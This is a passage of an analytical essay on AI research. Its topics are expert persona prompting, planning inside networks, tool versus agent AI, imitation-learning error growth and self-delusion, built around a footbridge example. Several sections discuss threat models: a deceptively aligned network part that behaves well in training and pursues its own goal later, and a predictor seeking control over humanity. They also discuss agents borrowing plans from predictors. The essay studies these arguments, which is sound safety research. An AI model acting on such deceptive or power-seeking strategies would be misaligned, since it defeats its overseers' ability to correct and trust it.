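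A second possible explanation is that exam questions are the wrong test. Picking one option out of ten draws mainly on recall, and a persona might help only where the work needs a plan. The results from Hu and colleagues give this some support, since the losses were clearest on recall and several open-ended categories improved. But the 27 tasks used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues included mathematics problems that the models had to work through and answer in their own words, and expert labels helped little there. The coding score in the MT-Bench results also fell. None of these tasks is long enough to resemble a footbridge report, so the explanation is still possible, mostly because few people have tested it.

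The remaining explanation is that a job title is weaker evidence of skill than a page of expert work. The best evidence for this is still the Codex experiment, in which giving the model correct or buggy examples changed the quality of its new code. *mimeo* (2026) points out that most persona studies use only a name and a role. It proposes compiling experts' public writings into files of guidance for a model, which is closer to providing a page of expert work.

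However, a longer description of an expert doesn't give the model a sample of expert work. The long personas, which lowered MMLU scores more than the short ones did, described an expert in detail but contained no expert work. Practical guidance also has a mixed record. According to *mimeo*, an evaluation called SWE-Skills-Bench tested 49 public guidance files on about 565 real software tasks and found almost no effect.

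Extra text can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained to reason step by step by copying a stronger model's worked answers. Every persona improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the right field did no better than a random persona. The researchers think the added length set off longer chains of reasoning. The persona's content did have some effect in an ordinary chat model, where the matching expert generally did better than a random one, even though expert personas lowered the overall score.

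A test could separate these explanations by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same problems after four openings of equal length: unrelated text, a claim of expertise, a page of correct work by an expert, and a page of a novice's errors. If the Assistant is already a competent author, the expert openings should help the base model far more than the post-trained one. If labels are just weak evidence, the page of expert work should help both models more than the claim does. If neither expert opening helps the base model, its own ability is probably the limit, whoever it imitates. Including some problems that take pages to solve would also show whether planning makes a difference.

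### Longer and more open-ended tasks

Newer studies use requests more like those professionals receive. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares a plain prompt, a generic expert, and expert roles that software picks to suit the question. Role prompts did best when users wanted advice, and in medicine and psychology, where a cautious, structured answer is useful. They can also make answers wordier, more hedged and harder to read, and an average score may hide this trade-off. Related work that *mimeo* summarises found plain prompts better for technology, science, finance and law, and a footbridge is closer to those subjects.

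*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) takes substantial tasks to which real users had attached personas and runs each task with and without the persona. It measures the depth of expert content, whether the answer completes the necessary steps, how strictly it follows instructions, and how many specific claims about the world have no support. The last measure matters most to a builder. An engineer's report normally states the bearing capacity of the soil, so a model imitating an engineer may supply a figure even when the prompt contains none, which would make the report more dangerous even though it looked more expert.

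Describing professional conduct in a prompt works no better as a general remedy than giving a job title. In *R2A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) wrote a persona for an "accountable professional" who asks for missing information, admits when a task isn't feasible, questions faulty premises, and changes position only for good evidence. When they tested each habit on matching tasks, the same prompt helped on some, did little on others and worsened results on several. A professional has to judge when a question needs asking, and a fixed instruction does not supply that judgement. Zhang and colleagues got better overall results by training a model on the persona and then rewarding it for choosing the right response to each task, with no persona in the prompt.

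### A philosopher and a virtual laboratory

A lifetime's writing is about the strongest evidence a model can have of who the author is, and much stronger than a label. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and took four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to each question and tried to identify Dennett's.

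Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to tell his answers from a model's, and they picked his 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants could barely tell the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

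The imitation was good, but less good than the 51% suggests, because each line-up contained four machine answers and only one from Dennett. If the experts chose a machine answer 49% of the time, each machine answer received about 12% of their choices on average, compared with 51% for Dennett's.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled Dennett's, and philosophy has no agreed way to mark answers right or wrong. A few paragraphs can sound like Dennett without containing an argument he would defend under questioning. The experiment does show that specialists cannot reliably recognise an imitation by reading it.

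The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025, is a test from biology with a physical result. Language models played the members of a research group whose task was to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A "principal investigator" set the agenda and created specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and a "scientific critic" looked for mistakes. Humans wrote about 1% of the words. The project took a few days, according to Stanford University (2025), where part of the team works.

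*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that the simulated team chose. The method started with four known nanobodies and considered changes to their building blocks. A model trained on protein sequences estimated which changes were biologically plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how proteins fit together, modelled the promising altered nanobodies against the virus, and a third program, Rosetta, estimated how tightly they would bind. The method then combined the three results in a weighted score.

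The scientists then made 92 of the designs in bacteria. More than 90% came out as soluble proteins, so the changes had not ruined the basic structure. Two showed promising new binding. One bound both the JN.1 and KP.3 variants and still bound the original strain. The other bound JN.1, which its parent nanobody could not do. This is a modest yield, and nobody had yet shown that the proteins could stop an infection or be safe in a patient. But the plan did pass a laboratory test, which is much harder than being graded by another language model.

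The job titles' contribution is far less certain. Kim and colleagues write that teams of generic agents kept repeating the same arguments and often failed to settle on a strategy, while the specialists sensibly chose to improve known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. In *With no need for sleep or food*, an account from CZ Biohub, which ran the experiments, the researchers say varied roles gave better results than one agent working alone, and that the critic was "quite essential" and reduced false statements.

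Neither account quantifies these comparisons or reports any nanobodies from a team without roles. The roles also changed several things at once. A critic adds a round of checking, and dividing the work among specialists ensures that an agent considers each part of the problem. Both could help even if the word "immunologist" had no effect on what the model knows about immunology. Specialist programs also did much of the design work, and they would have scored the same proteins identically whatever titles the agents had. To isolate the effect of the titles, researchers would have to repeat the meetings with untitled agents, keeping the tasks, checks and programs the same, and then make and test those designs too.

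## Where the planning happens when an expert is imitated

A design report contains a plan as well as calculations. Suppose that, according to the site data for the footbridge, the steel truss will weigh 30 tonnes and the only crane able to reach the river bank can lift 12 tonnes. The truss can't go up in one piece, or in two halves of 15 tonnes, so a competent engineer would have it made in three sections of 10 tonnes. That decision affects the report long before the order of assembly is described, because the drawings near the front must already show two joints dividing the span into thirds.

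To predict this report well, a model has to give "two" a high probability where the drawings list the joints. A model that had not worked out the lift might give equal probability to one, two, three and four joints. Its loss on this word, under the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, would be 1.39, compared with 0.11 for a model that gives "two" a probability of 0.9. Training therefore favours models that can compute something as good as the engineer's plan, at least when the problem is new and no similar report supplies the answer.

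This is the main reason to think a good imitation of an expert involves real planning, but it doesn't show whether anything in the process has a goal. There are four places to look for one.

| Possible holder of a goal | What the goal would be in the footbridge case |
|---|---|
| The simulated expert | The engineer in the report wants a bridge that stands |
| The planning machinery | Part of the network searches for an assembly order the crane can manage |
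| The predictor as a whole | The system picks its words to bring about some result, such as the town building the bridge |
| The people who carry out the plan | The council wants a crossing and pays a contractor to build one |

A goal in one of these places does not automatically create a goal in another. In *Simulators*, janus argued that the predictor need not share the simulated expert's goal. Given different openings, a base model can continue the engineer's report or the letters of a saboteur who wants the bridge to fall, and it can't share both aims. janus called this claim the prediction orthogonality thesis, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is basically right. The thesis is compatible with the predictor having a goal that fits with predicting both characters, such as predicting accurately. Examining the planning machinery is a useful first step in finding out whether the predictor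 has such a goal.

### What it takes to predict a planner

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting people is harder than being one of them. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The person who wrote "8,633, 89, 97" chose the two primes and multiplied them, but a predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. With large enough primes, nobody knows how to factor the product in a reasonable time.

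Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. To predict a results section, a model has to anticipate measurements that the scientist only had to copy down. It also has to work out which mistakes a particular person would make. And it has a fixed amount of computation per word to predict a verse that the writer may have spent an hour on. Yudkowsky concludes that this training can require more than human intelligence. He adds that, since predicting humans is a different task from being one, it would be surprising if the resulting models thought the way humans do.

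If he is right, the process that produces the word "two" in the bridge report may work nothing like an engineer's mind. In that case, we could infer little about the process from the engineer's good character.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but he thought the comparison of difficulty was confused. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding as much of the world as predicting the internet perfectly would. Comparing the two tasks therefore requires specifying how well each must be done. Humans would fail at GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level, and GPT-4 would fail at the human task at the human level. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a system trained on human text can't surpass the people who wrote it. They agree on that. His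 further claim, that the models will think in alien ways, has much less support, because a training objective does not determine which solution training finds.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would write, or through the reasoning it predicts that person would write. This question matters more for expert conditionals. For example, a user who wants to forecast how a news story will turn out could have the model predict the outcome directly, or have it predict someone reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people.

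Christiano expected copying to be the most useful method for most economically important tasks. An extremely strong predictor would gain almost nothing from copying, but he thought AI would transform the world well before reaching that strength. He also doubted that we can learn much about models that are far from perfect from how hard perfect prediction is. For example, if each player in a game of rock paper scissors sees the opponent's move beforehand in an unbreakable code, perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random.

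Written-out reasoning also changes where the planning happens. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it makes a good reasoner a more likely author and divides one hard prediction into several easier ones, which gives the model more computation in total. Suppose the report states that 30 tonnes exceeds the crane's limit, then that 15 tonnes does too, then that 10 tonnes does not. Each line is easy to predict from the one before, and an outsider can check it. If the two joints appear in the drawings before any such passage, the network has to work them out internally, within the fixed number of layers it runs for each token.

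The way a human divides up a problem may not suit the model, because some subtasks that are easy for people are hard for a network, and vice versa. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to making predictors competitive with agents. A prompt could describe an engineer whose strengths resemble the model's own, but such an engineer would look more like an AI, so the model might predict an AI instead.

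### Signs of planning inside networks

Chess is a convenient example because chess programs traditionally plan explicitly, by trying out moves, the opponent's replies and further moves, then comparing the resulting positions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million weights on data from 10 million games to predict how the program Stockfish would rate each available move. The network played without trying out any moves and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

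A predictor can therefore reproduce much of what a planner achieves without running the planner's procedure. The network still fell short of Stockfish, whose searches produced the training data. The experiment does not show what the network computes in place of an explicit search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied a different chess network, Leela Chess Zero, which learned from games it played against itself. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they altered the network's activations on individual squares. Altering the activations on the square where a piece should land two turns later was unusually damaging to the network's choice of its current move. A simple probe could also extract the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

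That is good evidence that Leela looks ahead within a single pass through its network. But Leela was trained to win, not to predict people, so the result shows only that a network of this general type can represent a plan.

Evidence from language is closer to the case of the bridge report. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, internal features associated with "rabbit" were active, and the line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. The model had represented the last word of the line in advance, and that representation shaped the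 words before it.

Models do not always plan ahead. The later paper *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) gave the same kind of rhyming task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised, choosing the rhyming word only when it came to write it. On short programming problems, the model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, switching between similar problems and even from one token to the next. Post-training refined planning that was already present in the base model, which suggests that ordinary prediction can produce some planning on its own.

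A rhyme requires planning perhaps eight words ahead, while the joints in the footbridge depend on a lift that comes many pages later. No experiment described here traces a plan that long inside a network. The experiments do make it hard to argue that a predictor merely strings together plausible phrases, but none of them found a goal that lasted beyond the chess position or the poem.

### Whether a planning part makes the whole an agent

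Hubinger and colleagues argue that, up to the max-human level, developers can get the same long-term planning by predicting humans as by building agents. Such planning is the usual argument for building agents. The one exception they make is that an agent might be better at managing its own internal resources, such as time and attention. Predicting a human engineer doesn't provide that skill, because the engineer is managing a different mind.

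They think a competent predictor would have to acquire the skill itself. Their example is a model predicting tomorrow's posts on a web forum. It can't model the whole world in equal detail, so it has to select the parts that matter for those posts. Similarly, a model predicting the bridge report would have to put enough computation into the lift and not too much into whether the engineer writes "girder" or "beam". Ordinary training puts some weight on synonyms, since every word counts towards the penalty. Fixing the layout and tone in the prompt makes those details easy to predict and leaves more capacity for the engineering.

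Even the strongest supporters of conditioning accept that such a predictor is a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for whatever scores well by some internal standard. They therefore allow that a good predictor may contain something with a goal, namely the accuracy of its current prediction. Their approach requires that this goal never extend beyond that prediction.

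Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that a part of the system that directs attention would seek control over humanity and its resources. He reasoned that this part is working towards accurate predictions, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with such control.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, try to refute this argument and five others like it. They consider any system trained to imitate human actions, including a language model trained on human text. They argue that a system that gained total control over humanity and then accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would accept extinction. Training pushes towards good imitation, so anyone who claims that a system trained this way would cause extinction needs a careful argument at every step.

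Their answer on attention concerns what the attention-directing part could learn about the effects of its choices. Those choices have only ever changed which computation runs next, so a model of consequences that stops when the computation ends explains all of that history. Adding effects on the outside world would make the model more complicated without helping the current prediction. Even if the part knew a lot about the Earth, to compare its options it would have to represent what would happen there if a certain computer held different values from the ones it actually holds, and nothing in the data shows that.

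This account of what training favours is plausible but unproven. It assumes that training selects simpler explanations, and that computers are built well enough that running a calculation doesn't accidentally affect the outside world. It fits the narrow goal that Hubinger and colleagues describe, which ends with each prediction. If training somehow produced a goal of predicting well over the next ten years, the outside world would matter again.

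Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that if a predictor can simulate an expert working out how to reach an end, the ability to work out means to ends exists somewhere inside the predictor. He argued that this ability would then lead to the conclusion that controlling people is the best means. Cohen and Hutter reply that people pursue their ends fairly lazily, and that an imitator needs to do no more than that. They also find a gap in the reasoning, because a planning routine produces a plan without carrying it out. The routine must be given a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the actions are sending emails and making payments, the routine only produces a list of emails and payments in the computer's memory.

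The routine could only carry out its plan if it treated writing values into that memory as its available actions. Predicting an engineer doesn't require this, since engineers don't act by writing values into a model's memory. In the footbridge case, the routine finds a way to lift the truss, and the only result is a higher probability for the word "two". I think this explains how a network can contain a planner without being one, provided that the network uses its planning only to predict.

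Three of the other arguments challenge that proviso. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has to fit all its data. Most of the data shows ordinary human effort, and a rule that switched to ruthless optimisation in a few settings would be cumbersome. No human action in the data looks like taking over the world to guarantee a result.

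Christiano's argument, which he considered possible rather than likely, is that a thorough predictor has to weigh many explanations of its data. In one of them, intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data and will insert well-timed errors to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that such beings would have to choose our world from all the worlds worth influencing. The hypothesis that the data comes from one of those worlds explains the same observations without the beings, so it is simpler.

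The argument from deception has the most influence on practical safety work. Part of the network might acquire its own goal, predict accurately during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue the goal once people start using the model. Cohen and Hutter object that this part would need to represent a world that continues after the next training update and have a belief about which part of that world it is, though it can predict well without either. They also object that the network would need a separate part to do the imitation. During training, the deceptive part would only approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should repurpose the deceptive part's weights.

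Cohen and Hutter grant that this second objection is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. Parts that share weights are harder to separate. Hubinger, who helped write the 2019 paper that contained the deception argument, still ranked deceptive models among the most dangerous and difficult problems in the field when he and his colleagues proposed conditioning in 2023. They did, however, expect the problem to be easier with predictors. Cohen and Hutter's remaining rebuttal deals with a model that treats its text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI.

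Their main argument has a serious weakness. No human has gained total control over humanity, but none has been able to, so we can't learn from history whether people with that power would refrain from using it, and a model trained on history has no examples to imitate. One response is that most people want less and less as they get richer, and hardly anyone would want everybody else dead. Both claims are believable, but they extrapolate to a situation nobody has seen. The argument works best for an imitator whose abilities remain near the human range, where much of the safety comes from the limit on those abilities. It also covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser harms, such as an accurate imitation of a corrupt contractor falsifying weld inspections.

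Another argument starts from what the task requires. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Yudkowsky has long worked, argues that long projects run into obstacles, so a system that completes one must keep finding ways around them. Such a system behaves as though it wants the result, whatever is going on inside it. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make a similar argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). They argue that new research meets obstacles nobody foresaw, so the system can't take its responses from past examples and has to choose them based on the outcome it is after.

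When the model is used to write a single report, a defender of conditioning can argue that the simulated engineer does the planning. The engineer foresees that a bridge's truss will be too heavy and works around it, and the model predicts the result. This defense is weaker when someone runs the model repeatedly and gives it updates from the building site. The system as a whole then corrects for problems and moves toward a finished bridge, even if each run is only a prediction.

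If a predictor had a goal of its own, its probabilities should lean towards that goal where an honest estimate would not. The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues tests for this bias, and the base model's roughly even split is mildly reassuring. A bias could still be too small to notice, or could appear only in situations nobody has tried. The post-trained model's preference for the harmless result is less surprising, because reinforcement learning is a more direct source of goals. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents kept close to a purely predictive base.

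### Tools, and the people who use them

The idea of getting plans from software that doesn't act on them is older than large language models. Karnofsky (2012) put it forward in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he argued that the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had ignored the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver may ignore that route, and the program has no motive to trick the driver into taking it.

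Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows. He thought people should picture very capable AI working this way by default, since nearly all existing software could. If a tool needed more data, it could show its users what to collect and why.

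*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises two points from Yudkowsky's reply, that building a tool AI is far from trivial and that it is not obviously how general AI should or will develop. Even route-finding software doesn't check every route, and a planner for open-ended problems could examine only a tiny fraction of the options, so its shortcuts would affect which plans it found. Displaying the answer is also harder than it sounds. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason may be a tree of billions of positions. A user who receives a DNA sequence for a new medicine may be unable to check that the protein will fold as promised. If designers respond by scoring plans on how well users understand or like them, the search will favour whatever produces that reaction, including misleading explanations.

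Imitating an expert avoids some of the risk of choosing a plan that exploits flaws in how plans are scored. Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that scores highest, so it will find any action that exploits such a flaw. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same danger in using a predictor to plan directly. Someone who always picks the action after which cameras are predicted to show the happiest people may get an action that only fools the cameras. A model that predicts the engineer's report gives the report an engineer would probably write, instead of searching for the one that scores highest with the council, and most engineers aren't trying to exploit the council's method of judging reports. The benefit shrinks if the user draws ten thousand reports and keeps the one that an automatic grader scores highest, because the user is then searching for a high score again.

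Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will not stay tools, because systems restricted to computing answers for humans will be less intelligent and less efficient than systems that act. He also lists ways a question-answering system could go wrong. It might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world so that the answers became easier to predict. A system would do either only if it selected answers for their effects, and ordinary pretraining does not reward that. His economic argument is more convincing, since an agent that can order the steel and rebook the crane saves the council from paying someone to read each recommendation and act on it.

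Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument, in which developers build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that people reckless enough to do that would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so the remedy was security against them. That may be a fair point about theory, but it doesn't make tools more likely to stay tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. Developers now sell many systems that plan, act, look at the result and plan again. A predictor may be at the centre of such a system, but the argument that the predictor has no goals does not extend to the whole system.

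People who follow a plan by hand also supply the goal and the actions, and the plan can hurt them even if nobody intended it. Cranes lift less as they reach further out. If the 12-tonne limit in the site data holds only close to the bank, the ten-tonne middle section of the footbridge is too heavy for the crane at that distance, and a contractor who trusts the report could drop it into the river. A real engineer might have phoned the crane company before finishing the drawings. The model can write that the engineer phoned, and even write a convincing reply, without anyone having contacted the company.

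A correct plan can be just as dangerous if someone uses it to do harm, since a model that predicts a competent engineer well can probably predict a competent saboteur too. *llms as a planning overhang* extends this concern to later AI systems. It argues that language models used as tools may not threaten anyone directly, but they build up a stock of planning ability that would make the threat grow faster once agents with their own aims arrive. Such an agent would not need to be a good planner itself if it could get the plan from a predictor.

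## From a single document to a long project

A model can write the footbridge report in one run. Building the bridge takes months, during which someone has to test the ground, order the steel, answer the contractor and change the drawings when a part arrives damaged. To get all this from the model, the council would have to run it hundreds of times on a growing project record, much of which would be the model's own earlier output.

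The closest research field is imitation learning, in which developers train a system to choose the actions a demonstrator would choose. Next-token prediction is a special case where each token is an action, so results about robots and self-driving cars are also relevant to language models.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model makes one wrong decision in a thousand when developers test it on records of an engineer's past projects. Over 100 decisions, that suggests an average of 0.1 mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the true figure can be far higher, because an imitator's mistakes change the situations it meets later. Their bound is:

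cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

Here ε is the error rate in situations the expert met, T is the number of steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra loss could be as high as 10, a hundred times the simple estimate.

The bound grows with the square of T because a longer project gives the model more chances to make its first mistake and also leaves more steps that the mistake can affect. Suppose the model orders truss sections with bolt holes in the wrong places. It then has to decide how to join sections that don't fit. The engineer never faced that problem, so the engineer's records contain no example of how to solve it, and in the worst case the model gets every later decision wrong.

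*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the sum for that case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it spoils that step and all those after it, T − t + 1 in total. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the average number of spoiled steps is:

| Decisions | If errors don't spread | If the model never recovers | Bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
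| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

About nine in ten projects with 100 decisions contain no mistake. The rest lose about half their steps, which produces the average of 4.9.

In most real projects, mistakes do less damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most uTε if the model has an error rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an engineer could correct any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound for 100 decisions would fall from 10 to 0.5.

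Their training method, DAgger, is meant to produce that kind of model. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the model is trained again with those answers added to the data. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It would be harder to use for bridges, because giving the expert enough mistakes to correct would require either letting the model ruin many bridges or simulating the damage accurately.

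### When length does not matter

For language models, the quadratic bound may be too gloomy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained with the logarithmic penalty, which is the one used in pretraining. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) ÷ n

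The shortfall is how far the imitator's average score falls below the expert's. R is the largest possible total score, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The formula does not include the length of the project.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, which assumes a fixed error rate per step, because Foster and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of complete demonstrations. Their proof uses the chance that the imitator and the expert differ at least once in a project. Both face the same situation until they first differ, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in charge. One can therefore estimate it from the expert's records alone, without knowing how the imitator behaves after they differ. The logarithmic penalty suits this argument because adding it up over a record is equivalent to scoring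 the probability of the whole record.

The result assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, that the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that the total score stays within a fixed range, for example 1 if the bridge opens safely and 0 if it doesn't. If every step earns its own score, the shortfall can grow in proportion to length. If the expert's choices also vary, as people's do, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. In the team's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length. Small tests on text generation gave broadly similar but more mixed results.

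For a bridge, the harder problem may be finding enough demonstrations. Finished design reports are common, but it is probably much rarer to find a complete record of a project that runs from the first site visit to the opening and includes the mistakes and abandoned ideas.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that errors can grow with length again when no candidate model matches the expert. This is probably the more realistic case, since a model of limited size can't reproduce the whole range of human writing exactly. Even if the best available model is close to the expert, next-token prediction can settle on one that is farther away. On a standard squared measure, its distance from the expert can exceed the best model's by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

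No method that adds up a separate penalty for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. Another method avoids it but needs an impractical amount of computation. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can remove the growth altogether. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an efficient method can reduce the growth by any fixed factor.

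*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models are more likely to make a mistake when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in a model's history, its accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further. Larger models were no more resistant. Author inference would predict that earlier errors make later ones more likely, and also that Codex would write worse code after buggy examples, as it did.

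Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering maintained stable accuracy whatever the planted error rate. A model that works out each answer afresh may depend less on the pattern of earlier answers. These models were also trained differently from ordinary ones, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause.

### A guess that becomes evidence

An imitator can also copy a decision without having the information behind it. Suppose the ground by the river is equally likely to be firm, and need 8-metre piles, or soft, and need 16-metre ones. An engineer tests the soil and picks the matching depth 95% of the time. The model's prompt contains no soil test, so the model can only guess, and it writes "8 metres". In its training data, the ground was firm in 95% of the cases where an engineer wrote that, so when the model predicts the next line, it puts the chance of firm ground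 at 95%, even though nobody has tested the soil.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. The page is a good prediction of what a design report looks like, since many real reports specify 8-metre piles in firm ground, but it doesn't describe the ground at this town's river bank.

The delusion does more damage once real results arrive. Suppose the contractor tests the ground with a method that is right 80% of the time, and the result is "soft". A model that has counted its own guess as evidence still puts the chance of firm ground at 83%, and may write that the test was faulty. If it had ignored the guess, it would put the chance at 20%.

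Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions. In the notation of causal reasoning, "do(8 metres)" means that something other than the engineer's usual process set the depth:

P(firm | 8 metres) = 0.95

P(firm | do(8 metres)) = P(firm) = 0.5

The model can still learn from the effects of its choice. If the crew drives an 8-metre pile and it sinks without resistance, that is evidence of soft ground.

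They compared the two calculations on a gambling problem with five slot machines. One machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew the best machine chose it 60% of the time, and the imitator had to copy the expert without being told which machine was best. In three runs of twenty rounds, the imitator treated its past choices as evidence. It settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a worse one in the other two. In three runs where it treated its past choices as interventions, it found the best machine every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but they show how an imitator can settle on a bad choice by treating its own earlier choices as evidence.

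The remedy is hard to build into training because it requires knowing what the expert knew, which recordings alone don't generally reveal. If the model picks 8 metres where the recorded engineer picked 16, the rest of the recording shows only what followed from 16. An expert who is present can provide the missing signal by saying what they would have done at each point, much as in DAgger. But DAgger's advantage shrinks as a model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion persists regardless of the model's size or how many recordings it has learned from.

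A simpler fix for the footbridge is to put the soil test in the prompt. Once the prompt includes the hidden fact, both calculations give the same answer. But the people writing the prompt have to know which facts the engineer relied on.

### When the model recognises its own work

As the project record grows, more of it comes from the model, and the model may infer this. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model assigns all its probability to being the author, any continuation is an accurate prediction, because whatever it writes is what the author would have written.

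A short calculation shows how sure it would have to be. Let w be the probability the model gives to being the author, p the engineer's distribution over continuations, and q the model's own. An accurate prediction must satisfy:

q = (1 − w)p + wq

For any w below 1, the only solution is q = p, so an ideal predictor still writes what the engineer would. At w = 1, every q is a solution. But real models make errors, and an error in computing the right-hand side is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − w). At w = 0.99, an error of 0.1 percentage points becomes 10 percentage points.

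Whether a model becomes that certain depends on whether it is better at recognizing its own text than at writing text that passes for someone else's. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier, for the same reason they doubt anyone can disguise a prompt. For both problems, they prefer a model that continues any text as though it were a real page, even if the model wrote that text itself.

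### What the engineer knows and learns

A prompt can include the results of a soil test, but much of an expert's judgement is harder to write down. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. She has a feel for how often each one wants local specialities or a Michelin star, but she couldn't write down the probabilities. An imitator can still learn them by observing enough of her choices.

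A model can therefore learn judgement that experts never wrote down, provided it shows in many recorded decisions. The model has difficulty when the judgement depends on something the record leaves out. For example, an engineer might stop the piling because the rig sounds wrong. If the site diary contains only the decision to stop, a model can learn that engineers sometimes stop, but not when to stop.

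An engineer also learns during the project. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so anything it learns then has to fit in its input text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this is a deep limit on imitation, and he proposes a test using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Developers would train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then train a second network to predict how it had improved. Byrnes is confident that the second network could not continue the improvement to 3500 without playing games itself or changing its weights. He thinks the same limit applies to human understanding, so a predictor can reproduce what people work out in seconds, but not what they work out over weeks and months.

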